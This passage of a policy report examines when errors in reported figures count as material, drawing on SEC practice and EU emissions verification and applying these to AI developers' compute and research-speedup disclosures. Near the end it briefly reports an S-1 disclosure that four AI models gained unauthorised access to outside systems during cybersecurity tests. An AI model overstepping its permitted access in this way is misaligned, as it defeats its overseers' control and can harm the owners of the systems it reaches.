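Auditors also have to avoid allowing for the same imprecision twice. The PCAOB's rules ordinarily accept any estimate within the reasonable range. If the auditor also raises the materiality level because the item is hard to measure, the company gets a second allowance for the same uncertainty. The EU's emissions rules separate the two allowances by excluding permitted uncertainty from the definition of a misstatement.

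Under paragraph 130, imprecision can excuse a deviation, but it does not make the figure more useful. An investor who needs to know whether the lawsuit will cost more than $15 million cannot find out from an estimate of $20 million if the true cost could be $10 million. The investor also needs the range. The same problem arises with research speedup, because a regulator may need more precision than any available method can provide.

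### How companies and the SEC apply the factors

Companies have strong reasons to argue that an error is immaterial. If an error in past accounts is material, the company has to restate them and file a public notice warning investors not to rely on the old figures. If it is immaterial, the company can leave it uncorrected or correct it much less conspicuously in later accounts.

Acito and colleagues studied 108 exchanges between companies and the SEC that show how managers make this argument. In 76 of them, managers stated how much the error had changed earnings. In three-quarters of those 76, they reported an effect of at least 7.9 percent in one or more periods, although they had judged the errors immaterial. The researchers found no evidence that managers left out the worst periods to make the errors look smaller.

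About half of the companies discussed all nine factors in SAB 99, and a tenth discussed none. About 40 percent admitted that at least one factor counted against them but still concluded that the error was immaterial. In eight of the 108 cases the error had increased managers' pay, and in three it had turned a loss into a profit or the reverse. The most common admission, in 38 cases, was that the item could be measured precisely. Precision was also the factor most often left out by companies that discussed only some of the nine. The researchers suspect that managers avoid it because it often suggests that the error is material.

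Managers also made arguments of their own. In 47 percent of cases, they said that the error had little or no effect on the company's key measures. In 31 percent, they said that the profit or other benchmark was unusually low, an argument that was sometimes doubtful. In 17 percent, they pointed out that the share price had not reacted. SAB 99 explains why a small error may be material, but not whether circumstances can make a large error immaterial. In practice, the SEC often accepts that they can.

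The SEC questioned the company's analysis in only 17 of the 108 cases. In ten of them it asked for a more thorough explanation, and in seven it disagreed that the error was immaterial. It eventually accepted the company's analysis in four of those seven. The other three involved errors of 59, 93 and 222 percent of the figures affected, and only one of these companies filed the public notice. The SEC asked another, whose error amounted to 93 percent of its cash balance, to file the notice and label its accounts "restated". The company didn't file the notice and labeled its accounts "revised" instead, and the SEC took no further action.

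This record may mean that the SEC was lax, that it agreed with the companies' reasoning, or that it wanted to reserve formal restatements for clearly material errors. The study does not show which explanation is correct. Companies may also have improved their analyses after the SEC asked to see them, so the published versions may be stronger than the originals.

### Is the test too unpredictable?

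Lawyers criticised SAB 99 soon after it appeared. Zabel and Benjamin of Akin Gump argued that auditors rarely have direct evidence of what managers intended, so expecting them to judge it is unrealistic. They also argued that the additional factors would make audits more expensive. Because materiality now depended on all the circumstances, they expected that courts would seldom be able to settle it early and more cases would go through long and costly litigation.

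In 2001 the SEC charged an auditor of Sunbeam, a consumer products company, over accounts he had approved before the bulletin existed, which raised a question of fairness. He replied that the disputed entries were well within the 5 to 10 percent threshold that auditors used at the time. Harvey Pitt, who later became chairman of the SEC, argued that the bulletin departed from the accounting literature by implying that qualitative factors matter at least as much as size. Acito and colleagues report that in 2008 an SEC advisory committee raised the broader concern that too many restatements of small errors could confuse investors and delay more relevant information.

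The SEC staff said the bulletin did not change the law, and the courts have largely agreed. The appeals court in the Citizens Utilities case called it "thoroughly reasoned and consistent with existing law". The Supreme Court had already said in 1976 that materiality requires "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would conclude, and the FASB had rejected a numerical formula in 1980. The staff also encouraged companies to discuss unusual cases with them in advance.

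These replies address the charge that the bulletin invented a new standard, but they do not make the standard much easier to predict. A company still cannot know which factor a court will weigh most heavily. In correspondence with the SEC, this uncertainty seems to have favoured companies, since the SEC rarely overruled them. The study does not cover private lawsuits, where Zabel and Benjamin expected much of the cost to arise.

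Some of the uncertainty exists because companies and auditors have to guess what investors care about. A regulator can remove that part by publishing the thresholds at which it will act.

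## How do the EU's emissions rules apply their 2 and 5 percent levels?

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants, factories and airlines must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent amount of certain other gases. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can buy and sell them, so they have a market price.

The authority that receives a company's emissions report uses it mainly to work out how many allowances the company owes. Errors are therefore easy to value, because each tonne left out saves the company the price of one allowance. The law also fixes the materiality level, so an emissions verifier, unlike a financial auditor, does not choose the benchmark or the percentage.

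### A lower percentage for larger sites

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) governs how companies measure and report their emissions. It sorts sites into three categories by average annual emissions: category A up to 50,000 tonnes, category B up to 500,000, and category C above that.

Article 23 of the European Commission's verification regulation, 2018/2067, uses these categories to set the materiality level. The level is 5 percent of the total emissions reported for the year for category A and B sites, and 2 percent for category C sites. For airlines, it is 5 percent if they emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2 percent if they emit more.

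RiEnergia reports that the benchmark contract for allowances averaged 78.27 euros a tonne between January and August 2026 and ranged from 63 to 94 euros. Analysts at S&P Global expected 80 to 86 euros for the rest of the year. The table uses a rounded price of 80 euros and assumes that each site's emissions this year match its long-term average.

| Annual emissions (tonnes) | Category | Level | Tolerated error (tonnes) | Value at €80 |
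|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | A | 5% | 2,000 | €160,000 |
| 500,000 | B | 5% | 25,000 | €2 million |
| 500,001 | C | 2% | 10,000 | €800,000 |
| 1,250,000 | C | 2% | 25,000 | €2 million |
| 10,000,000 | C | 2% | 200,000 | €16 million |

When a site's emissions pass 500,000 tonnes, the tolerated error falls from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It returns to 25,000 only when the site emits 1.25 million tonnes. A site that emits a million tonnes is therefore allowed a smaller error, in tonnes, than a site that emits half as much.

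A lower percentage makes sense for large sites. At 5 percent, the report of a site that emits 10 million tonnes could be wrong by 500,000 tonnes, which is as much as the largest category B site emits in a year. Each missing tonne means one fewer allowance is surrendered, whichever site it comes from, so the authority should care about tonnes more than percentages. The sudden drop in the limit at 500,000 tonnes of emissions is harder to justify. The Commission could have avoided it by holding the limit at 25,000 tonnes for every site between 500,000 and 1.25 million, although the rule would have been a little more complicated.

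Operators cannot get a looser check by cutting a few tonnes from this year's figure, because a site's category depends on its average emissions in the previous trading period, which is 2013 to 2020 for reports made now. A site that averaged 490,000 tonnes in those years and emits 520,000 today still has a 5 percent level, or 26,000 tonnes. A site that averaged 510,000 and emits 480,000 today has a 2 percent level, or 9,600 tonnes, which looks unfair because it now emits less than the first site. If the old average is missing or no longer representative, the operator must use a conservative estimate.

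### What happens to the errors a verifier finds

Suppose a paper mill in category B reports 224,000 tonnes of emissions. Its materiality level is 5 percent of that, or 11,200 tonnes, worth about 900,000 euros. The verifier uses that figure from the start to estimate how long the work will take and decide how much data to sample. The verifier then traces the reported numbers back to meters and invoices, recalculates them and visits the site.

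During the visit, the verifier finds that the mill left out a delivery of fuel for its back-up boiler. Burning that fuel produced 400 tonnes of emissions. This is less than 0.2 percent of the total, and a financial auditor could set aside an error of that relative size as clearly trivial. Under Article 22, however, the verifier must report every misstatement to the operator, and the operator must correct it. The mill adds the 400 tonnes to its report and pays about 32,000 euros more for allowances.

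The verifier also asks why the error happened. If the mill's accounts office never forwards invoices for the back-up boiler, other deliveries are probably missing too. The verifier then decides whether to take a larger sample and which part of the data the mill has to correct.

If the mill refuses to correct the error, the verifier adds the 400 tonnes to any other uncorrected errors and compares the total with the materiality level of 11,200 tonnes. The total is far below that level, so the verifier can still approve the report but must list the error in it. Under the monitoring regulation, the authority must then assess the error. It can replace the mill's figure with a conservative estimate, and it tells the mill which corrections to make, so the mill has little to gain by refusing.

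The 5 percent level thus mainly affects errors that nobody has found, because it determines how thoroughly the verifier has to look and what the verifier can promise afterwards. It is not a right to emit 5 percent more for free. Most of the American disputes over accounting errors could not arise under this rule, since they concern known errors that a company considered too small to correct.

The duty to correct every error is easier to impose on emissions reports than on company accounts. A mill can correct its report in February, before the authority receives it, but a company that restates last year's accounts has to withdraw figures that investors have already used. Reports that AI developers send to a regulator could follow the emissions rule if the check happens before submission.

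### Small errors that are still material

The verification regulation has two further tests for errors below the percentage.

One test concerns the error itself. A verifier may judge a small misstatement material after considering its size, its nature and the circumstances in which it occurred, much as auditors do under SAB 99. If the paper mill leaves out the back-up boiler again the next year, after the verifier has explained the problem, the missing tonnes are still few, but the verifier has reason to doubt the rest of the mill's data. Article 22 doesn't list factors as SAB 99 does with its nine, so verifiers have less guidance than auditors and more discretion.

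When the European Commission extended the verification system to new kinds of report in 2025, it said the purpose of this test was to ensure that errors below the materiality level "are not ignored" (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192*).

The other test is whether the error could affect how the authority treats the report. Suppose a site reports 498,000 tonnes every year but emits 501,000. The error is 0.6 percent, but it would put the site in category B instead of category C in the next trading period. The authority would then apply a 5 percent level to the site's reports instead of 2 percent, and could accept less precise meters. The site would also have to report on possible improvements to its monitoring every three years instead of every two. A verifier could reasonably call this error material.

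This test is useful to a regulator because it doesn't require anyone to predict which cut-offs will matter. If the authority later adds a duty that begins at 300,000 tonnes, an error that puts a site on the wrong side of that number becomes material without any change to the percentages. The test works only if the verifier knows how the authority uses the figures, which is fairly easy to find out here because the categories and duties are in published regulations.

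### Permitted uncertainty

Permitted uncertainty does not count as a misstatement, and the monitoring regulation limits how large it may be for each measurement.

The rules usually set four grades of precision, called tiers, for measuring the amount of fuel burned. Tier 1 allows an uncertainty of plus or minus 7.5 percent, tier 2 allows 5 percent, tier 3 allows 2.5 percent and tier 4 allows 1.5 percent. These figures apply to the whole year's measurement and describe a 95 percent confidence interval, so a tier 4 gas meter should give an annual total within 1.5 percent of the truth in 19 cases out of 20. The gas that refineries burn off in flares is harder to measure, so tier 1 allows 17.5 percent and even the best tier allows 7.5 percent.

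Larger sites generally have to use the highest tier for their main fuels, while category A sites may use lower ones. If the operator shows that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive, a category C site can move down one tier, and a category A or B site can move down two.

The paper mill burns natural gas containing 4,000 terajoules of energy a year, according to its meter. Its approved monitoring plan gives an emission factor of 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, and the mill assumes that all the gas burns completely. Its emissions are therefore 4,000 × 56, or 224,000 tonnes.

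Now suppose the meter reads slightly low, and the mill really burned 1.2 percent more gas than the meter recorded. Its true emissions were about 226,700 tonnes, so the report leaves out 2,700 tonnes, worth about 215,000 euros. This is not a misstatement, because the meter is a tier 4 instrument and the deviation is within its 1.5 percent limit. The mill therefore doesn't correct the report or pay for the missing tonnes.

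In another year the meter is exactly right, but an employee types in an emission factor of 55.4 instead of 56. The mill reports 221,600 tonnes, which is 2,400 too few. This shortfall is smaller than the one the meter caused, but it is a misstatement because the monitoring rules do not permit a wrong factor. The mill must correct it even though it is well below the materiality level, which is 11,080 tonnes for this report. If the employee had typed 52, the mill would have reported 208,000 tonnes, which is 16,000 too few. That exceeds that report's materiality level of 10,400 tonnes, so the verifier could not approve the report until the mill corrected it.

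Nobody can recover the lost 2,700 tonnes from the mill's records, because those records come from the meter, but anyone with the monitoring plan can see that the factor should have been 56. The rules therefore control meter error in advance, by specifying how accurate the meter has to be, and deal with the wrong factor afterwards, by requiring a correction. The verifier still checks evidence that the meter meets its limit, such as calibration certificates. If a calibration shows that the meter is outside the limit, the exclusion no longer applies, and the mill has to fix the problem without undue delay and notify the authority.

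The emissions rules show that a system can have both a limit on imprecision, like the Commission's 30 percent margin for AI training compute, and a separate materiality level.

### How precise a meter has to be

The monitoring regulation also contains a formula for deciding when better measurement is worth the money. The authority subtracts the better tier's uncertainty limit from the meter's current uncertainty, then multiplies the result by the fuel's average annual emissions over three years and by a reference price of 80 euros per allowance. If the better meter would cost more than this amount, the cost counts as unreasonable.

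Suppose the paper mill had an older meter with an uncertainty of 2.5 percent. Moving to 1.5 percent would improve the measurement by 1 percent of 224,000 tonnes, or 2,240 tonnes, which is worth 179,200 euros a year at 80 euros a tonne. If a new meter costs 50,000 euros a year over its lifetime, the mill has to buy it. For a small boiler that emits 10,000 tonnes, the same improvement is worth 8,000 euros a year, so the operator could keep the old meter. Improvements costing up to 4,000 euros a year in total never count as unreasonably expensive, except at sites with low emissions, where the limit is 1,000 euros.

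The formula is crude because a more precise meter does not usually recover 2,240 missing tonnes; the old one might have read too high as easily as too low. But unlike the customary 5 percent of profit, the formula is based on the figure's value to its users and the cost of accuracy, and anyone can repeat the calculation with a different price.

Permitted uncertainty can be larger than the materiality level. An operator that cannot reach even tier 1 for some fuels without unreasonable cost may use another method, as long as the uncertainty for the whole site stays within a cap. The cap is 7.5 percent in category A, 5 percent in category B and 2.5 percent in category C. A category C site could have an uncertainty of 2.5 percent and a materiality level of 2 percent. If its instruments read 2.5 percent low and undetected mistakes lower the reported total by another 2 percent, its emissions are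 about 4.5 percent higher than reported, and the verifier's approval was still correct.

A verifier who approves the site's report is reasonably sure that the company followed the rules with no more than 2 percent error. Someone who reads only the verification regulation could easily miss that the figure's accuracy also depends on the monitoring rules.

### When verification fails

Before giving an opinion, the verifier must submit the work to an independent reviewer who took no part in it. Article 27 then allows four opinions. The verifier can find the report satisfactory, which is possible only if it contains no material misstatement. Otherwise, the verifier states one of three problems:

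- The report contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct.
- The verifier could not obtain enough evidence.
- The operator departed from its monitoring plan in ways that leave the true figure too unclear.

A report can therefore fail even if the verifier has found no material error in it. For example, an operator that has lost its fuel records cannot defend its reported figure by arguing that nobody has proved it wrong.

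The operator has to send the authority its report and the verifier's opinion by 31 March. The European Commission's guide for operators, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), explains that the authority must make a conservative estimate of the emissions if the verifier could not approve the report. The authority must also do so if the operator misses the deadline. To make the estimate conservative, the authority chooses assumptions that ensure it is not too low.

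Suppose the paper mill loses several months of gas data, and the remaining evidence supports any total from 215,000 to 235,000 tonnes. The authority would choose a figure near 235,000. If the mill actually emitted 224,000 tonnes, it would have to hand over about 11,000 extra allowances, at a cost of 880,000 euros. This gives the mill a strong reason to keep good records, and the authority does not have to prove what the mill emitted.

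A company that hands over too few allowances also pays a penalty for each missing tonne. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the basic penalty is 100 euros, rising each year with inflation, and the names of penalised operators are public.

A low number of failed reports would be weak evidence that companies report accurately. Operators correct most errors before the verifier gives an opinion, so a first draft with twenty mistakes can become a satisfactory report. The number of failures mainly reflects how many operators could not or would not fix a problem in time, and it leaves out errors that the verifier missed. Operators also choose and pay their own verifiers, so a low failure rate could be a sign of lenient checking.

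A count of the errors that verifiers found and operators corrected would be more informative. Verifiers must record these errors in their internal files, which the authority can ask to see. A regulator of AI developers could require checkers to report such corrections from the start, to help it judge whether its materiality level was working.

### How the Commission chose a level for imports

In 2026 the EU began to charge importers of certain goods, such as steel and cement, for the emissions from making them. This carbon border adjustment mechanism is meant to make foreign producers face a carbon cost similar to that of EU producers. When an importer relies on a factory's actual emissions instead of default values, a verifier has to check the factory's report. The Commission therefore had to choose a materiality level for factories, most of which had never been part of the EU system.

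*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets the level at 5 percent of the emissions per tonne of each good. It also applies a 5 percent level to the figure used to adjust each good's charge to account for the free allowances that EU producers receive. The level is the same for small and large factories.

The choice of benchmark matters more here than the percentage. Suppose a steelworks makes 900,000 tonnes of steel coil and 10,000 tonnes of wire. Making a tonne of wire causes 1.8 tonnes of emissions, but the company wrongly assigns some of these to the coil and reports 1.5. This moves 3,000 tonnes of emissions from one product to the other but leaves the total for the steelworks correct, so a verifier who checked only the total would find no error.

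But the importer who buys the wire pays according to the figure for wire. At 80 euros per tonne of emissions, and before any adjustment for free allowances, the error saves that importer 24 euros on every tonne of wire. The error is 20 percent of the reported figure, four times the materiality level. If the steelworks sells its wire to the EU and its coil elsewhere, it has a clear incentive to make this mistake.

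An AI developer's total compute could likewise be correct while the figure for one model is too low, and the developer's duties under EU law depend on the compute for each model.

The trading system already had a rule like this. Some factories receive free allowances based on how much they produce. For the reports that determine those allowances, the verification regulation applies the 5 percent level separately to the output of each relevant product. In both cases, the Commission applied the level to the number that determines what somebody pays or receives.

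The Commission says it chose 5 percent to balance the accuracy of the calculation against the complexity and novelty of the verifiers' task. It may revise the levels as it gains practical experience, but it sets no date. It also requires verifiers to visit every factory in person in the first year. In later years they can sometimes replace the visit with a virtual one or skip it, but they must normally still visit at least every two years.

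This is a reasonable way to begin, but it does not explain why the level should be 5 percent rather than 4 or 8. In June 2025 the Commission extended the trading system's verification rules to reports on factories' progress towards climate neutrality and reports on the warming that aircraft cause other than through carbon dioxide. For similar reasons, mainly to limit the administrative burden, it chose a single level for all operators for each kind of report. California's rules for its own carbon market also use one level, 5 percent, for large and small emitters. The EU's lower level for its largest sites is therefore only one possible approach.

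The border regulation also treats errors below 5 percent slightly differently from the trading system. A draft, the European Commission's *Application of the principles for verification of declared embedded emissions* (2025), closely followed the trading system by counting such an error as material if it could affect how a user treats the factory's report. In the final version, the error is material if the verifier judges that its size and nature could affect the total reported emissions or other relevant information.

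The Commission does not explain the change. One possible reason is that a verifier at a steelworks in India may not know which importers will use the report, or for what. But almost any error affects the reported emissions to some extent, so the new wording does little to help the verifier decide which small errors matter. The draft at least directed the verifier to consider the people relying on the figure, including an importer whose bill depends on it.

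## What do AI and securities laws already treat as a material misstatement by an AI developer?

Unlike the emissions rules, the main AI laws do not set a materiality level. But California, New York and the EU all penalise AI developers for false or misleading statements, and California's law covers only those that are "materially" false or misleading. Developers that sell shares to the public are also accountable to their investors under securities laws, in which "material" has a settled meaning.

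### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), frontier developers may not make "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their frontier AI framework, the document explaining how they manage that risk. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

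SB 53's list of definitions does not include "materially", and the act also uses the word in other senses. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially" contribute to a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Presumably, a material risk is likely enough to take seriously, and a material contribution is large enough to count as a cause. Neither sense helps to decide how wrong a reported number has to be to count as a material misstatement.

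Whether the ban covers a wrong compute figure depends on how the developer uses the figure. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, and a FLOP count alone is not a statement about catastrophic risk. A wrong count becomes part of such a statement if the developer cites it to claim that a model is too small to be dangerous.

Research speedup is more likely to come up. Large developers must send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Suppose a developer writes in one that the risk is low because AI speeds up its research by a factor of only 1.4, so its safety staff can keep up. If the true factor is 2.3, that reason no longer holds, and a court could easily find the error material.

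The developer could still rely on the good-faith exemption, which works a little like permitted uncertainty in the emissions rules but has no numerical limit. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. A developer that chose a sensible method in advance and reported the result would therefore have a good defence even if other methods gave higher figures. The defence would be much weaker if the developer tried five methods and reported only the lowest result.

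A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among the final amendments, which also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The cap is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. CNBC figures quoted by the blogger Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, or about $1 million every twelve minutes.

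### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as similar to California's law in many respects, with a few important differences.

According to the National Law Review's summary, the original version prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act. "Materially" applies only to "misleading" here, so a developer that knowingly reported a false figure would have broken the rule however small the error, much as American companies can break the law by knowingly keeping inaccurate books. In California's phrase, "materially false or misleading", "materially"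 applies to false statements too.

The amended act still prohibits false or misleading statements, a duty that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists for all frontier developers, not only large ones. Governor Hochul's office put the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when it announced the agreement behind the amendments.

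New York could, in principle, define "material" without passing another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience with audited figures. But the office will have no auditors' reports on AI developers unless developers commission them voluntarily, because the final act dropped the third-party audits proposed earlier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

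### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no materiality condition. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Even a small error is an infringement if the provider was at least negligent, though the size of the error can affect the fine because the Commission must consider the infringement's seriousness. The emissions rules similarly require an operator to correct every misstatement the verifier finds.

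The AI Act also addresses compute more directly than California's law. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the computation used to train the model, and the Commission can request it. A FLOP count that omits a whole stage of training would be incorrect information, but an honest estimate within the Commission's 30 percent margin presumably would not. The act does not require providers to calculate a research speedup, so a false figure would matter only if it appeared in an answer to the Commission, for example about how the provider assesses systemic risk.

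The fines can be far larger than California's. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 turnover, and 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is already about $1 billion.

### Federal law and enforcement

Congress has considered overriding the state laws but does not appear to have done so. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Illinois has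 meanwhile become the third state with a law on frontier AI, by the count in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Enforcement has had little time to develop. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before 2 August 2026, New York's act does not apply yet, and California's is less than a year old. Courts usually define words like "materially" case by case, so developers may wait years for a reliable definition.

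### What Anthropic tells investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They can do so without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. For most later statements, such as blog posts and quarterly reports, they must show that it acted deliberately or recklessly. In both cases, "material" has the meaning the Supreme Court gave it in *TSC* and *Basic*.

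The SEC reviews these filings but does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

The compute figures that journalists took from the filing are in dollars, not FLOP. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the first half of the year. The totals reported for the company's future commitments vary widely:

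| Source | Commitments or planned spending on compute |
|---|---|
| Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | up to $567 billion |
| Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* | $750 billion |
| Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* | roughly $800 billion |
| The Register, quoted by Tsai | nearly $1 trillion |

The highest figure is about 75 percent above the lowest, most likely because the writers included different agreements or counted optional spending differently. None of them necessarily made a mistake. If a regulator asked only for a developer's "total compute", the answers could differ as much, and a materiality level of 5 percent would be meaningless until the regulator specified what to count.

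Anthropic has also published figures about AI in its own research. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By October, the headline of LeMagIT's report on the S-1, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), put Claude's share at 90 percent.

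These numbers could be accurate and still mislead someone who read them as a measure of research speedup. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, not eight times. Whether an investor would be misled depends on what the company says alongside the figure, because the legal test covers everything the investor knows.

A company might instead publish the speedup itself as an opinion, such as "we believe that AI has doubled the pace of our research." In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. If the company's own analyses had produced speedup estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, investors would probably want to know. A regulator would want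 the same information, and could require developers to report the range and the method with every speedup figure.

Much of what Anthropic writes about these subjects in the S-1 is a warning about what might happen. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that Claude contributes to the company's research. Such warnings don't fully protect a company. In a 2023 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic does report some past problems as facts. Mills notes that it disclosed that it had underestimated its compute needs and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity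 tests.

### Two errors, two readers

The same error can be very important to an investor and irrelevant to a safety regulator, or the reverse. The investor needs to know whether correcting it would change what a share is worth, while the regulator needs to know whether correcting it would change a judgement about danger or a decision based on that judgement.

Suppose a developer has Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026, with $8.945 billion in compute costs and, as The Register reported, an operating loss of $693 million. It then discovers that it left out 5 percent of its compute bill, about $447 million, because some invoices for chips that serve customers arrived late. The true loss is $1.14 billion, almost two-thirds larger than reported, and investors would certainly want to know. But the chips performed the same number of operations, so every FLOP count is still right, and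 a safety regulator would learn nothing about any model from the missing invoices.

Suppose the same developer reports that it trained a specialised model with 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its staff forgot to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the missing 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.4 million. That is less than 0.02 percent of the developer's compute bill for six months, and no investor would value the company differently because of it. But the error hides from the European Commission that the model is above the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and that the developer has duties it has not met.

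The investor might care if the Commission imposed a large fine, and SAB 99 does count an error's effect on regulatory compliance toward materiality. But the fine would probably be small for an honest mistake that the developer corrects promptly, and the error would still matter mainly to the regulator.

### The case for the investor definition

The strongest reason to borrow the investor definition is that American courts have applied it for half a century, lawyers and auditors know it, and listed companies already have systems for checking what they publish. A California judge interpreting "materially false or misleading" will probably look at securities cases anyway, because they use almost the same words.

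Investors can also pose a larger financial threat to a developer than a state attorney general can. If a false statement costs the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company 1 percent of their investment, they lose $10 billion, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. Shareholders could not recover all of that loss, but the threat of a lawsuit gives executives a good reason to check their figures.

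The two kinds of reader also share some interests. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that a serious safety incident, even one caused by another company's model, could damage its reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. An error that hides a serious danger may therefore also hide a financial risk.

### The case for the regulator's decisions

Investors count harm to other people only to the extent that it eventually costs the company money. California's legislators seem to have had a different kind of harm in mind, because the act excludes risks that would result in "loss of the value of equity", according to the California Assembly analysis. It would therefore be odd to judge false statements under that act by their effect on the share price.

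Investors and safety regulators may also worry about errors in opposite directions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A high research speedup is good news for its shareholders, so they would lose money if the company claimed a speedup of 2 and the real figure was 1.2. A safety regulator has more to fear from a company that reports 1.2 when the real figure is 2, because the company's safeguards may no longer be adequate. If such an understatement were revealed, the share price might rise, and shareholders who had kept their shares would have no loss to sue over. Those who had sold at too low a price could sue, but a regulator can hardly rely on them to do so.

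A test based on the company's finances would also be least demanding for the developers with the most compute, even though a developer's wealth doesn't make its model safer. The $1.4 million of computation missing from the specialised model is trivial for a developer that spends $9 billion in six months, but it would be 7 percent of a start-up's $20 million budget.

Many developers are not publicly listed and do not have to publish accounts or risk factors for investors. SB 53 and the AI Act still apply to them.

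A regulator could adapt the Supreme Court's test by replacing the reasonable investor with a reasonable official. For example, a misstatement could be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable official would consider it important in deciding whether a developer has a duty, whether it has met that duty, or whether its models need closer inspection. Under this test, the forgotten synthetic data would be material, but the late invoices would not. Courts could also use much of the reasoning in the securities cases.

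Such a test is easy to apply to compute, because the thresholds are public. For research speedup, a developer would have to guess which figures would worry an official. If it found that it had reported a speedup of 1.4 instead of 1.7, it could not look up whether any decision depended on the difference. The regulator could solve this only by deciding in advance what it would do at different speedups.

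## What size of error in reported compute should count as material?

An error in reported compute matters to a regulator mainly when it hides the fact that a duty applies. The thresholds at which duties begin are public, so a materiality level for compute can start from them instead of from a customary percentage. It also has to be compatible with the existing accuracy rule, the European Commission's 30 percent margin.

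### The Commission's 30 percent margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, because precise estimates can be hard to obtain. Providers must also document their assumptions, their method and the remaining uncertainty.

A provider should estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep monitoring its compute during training and for as long as it develops the model, in case the total crosses the threshold.

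The Commission applies the same 30 percent margin to compute estimates made before and after a training run. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, because a developer may extend a run that is going well or stop one that is not. But after the run, the developer has records of what its chips did and should be able to estimate compute much more accurately.

If a report is accurate to within 30 percent, the true total can be up to 1.3 times the reported figure. A model reported at between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ ÷ 1.3) and 10²⁵ could therefore be over the 10²⁵ threshold, even if its provider followed the guidelines. A model reported at 1.4 × 10²⁵ might also really be under the threshold, at 9.8 × 10²⁴, but its provider would have a good reason to check the figure because it would be taking on duties it does not owe.

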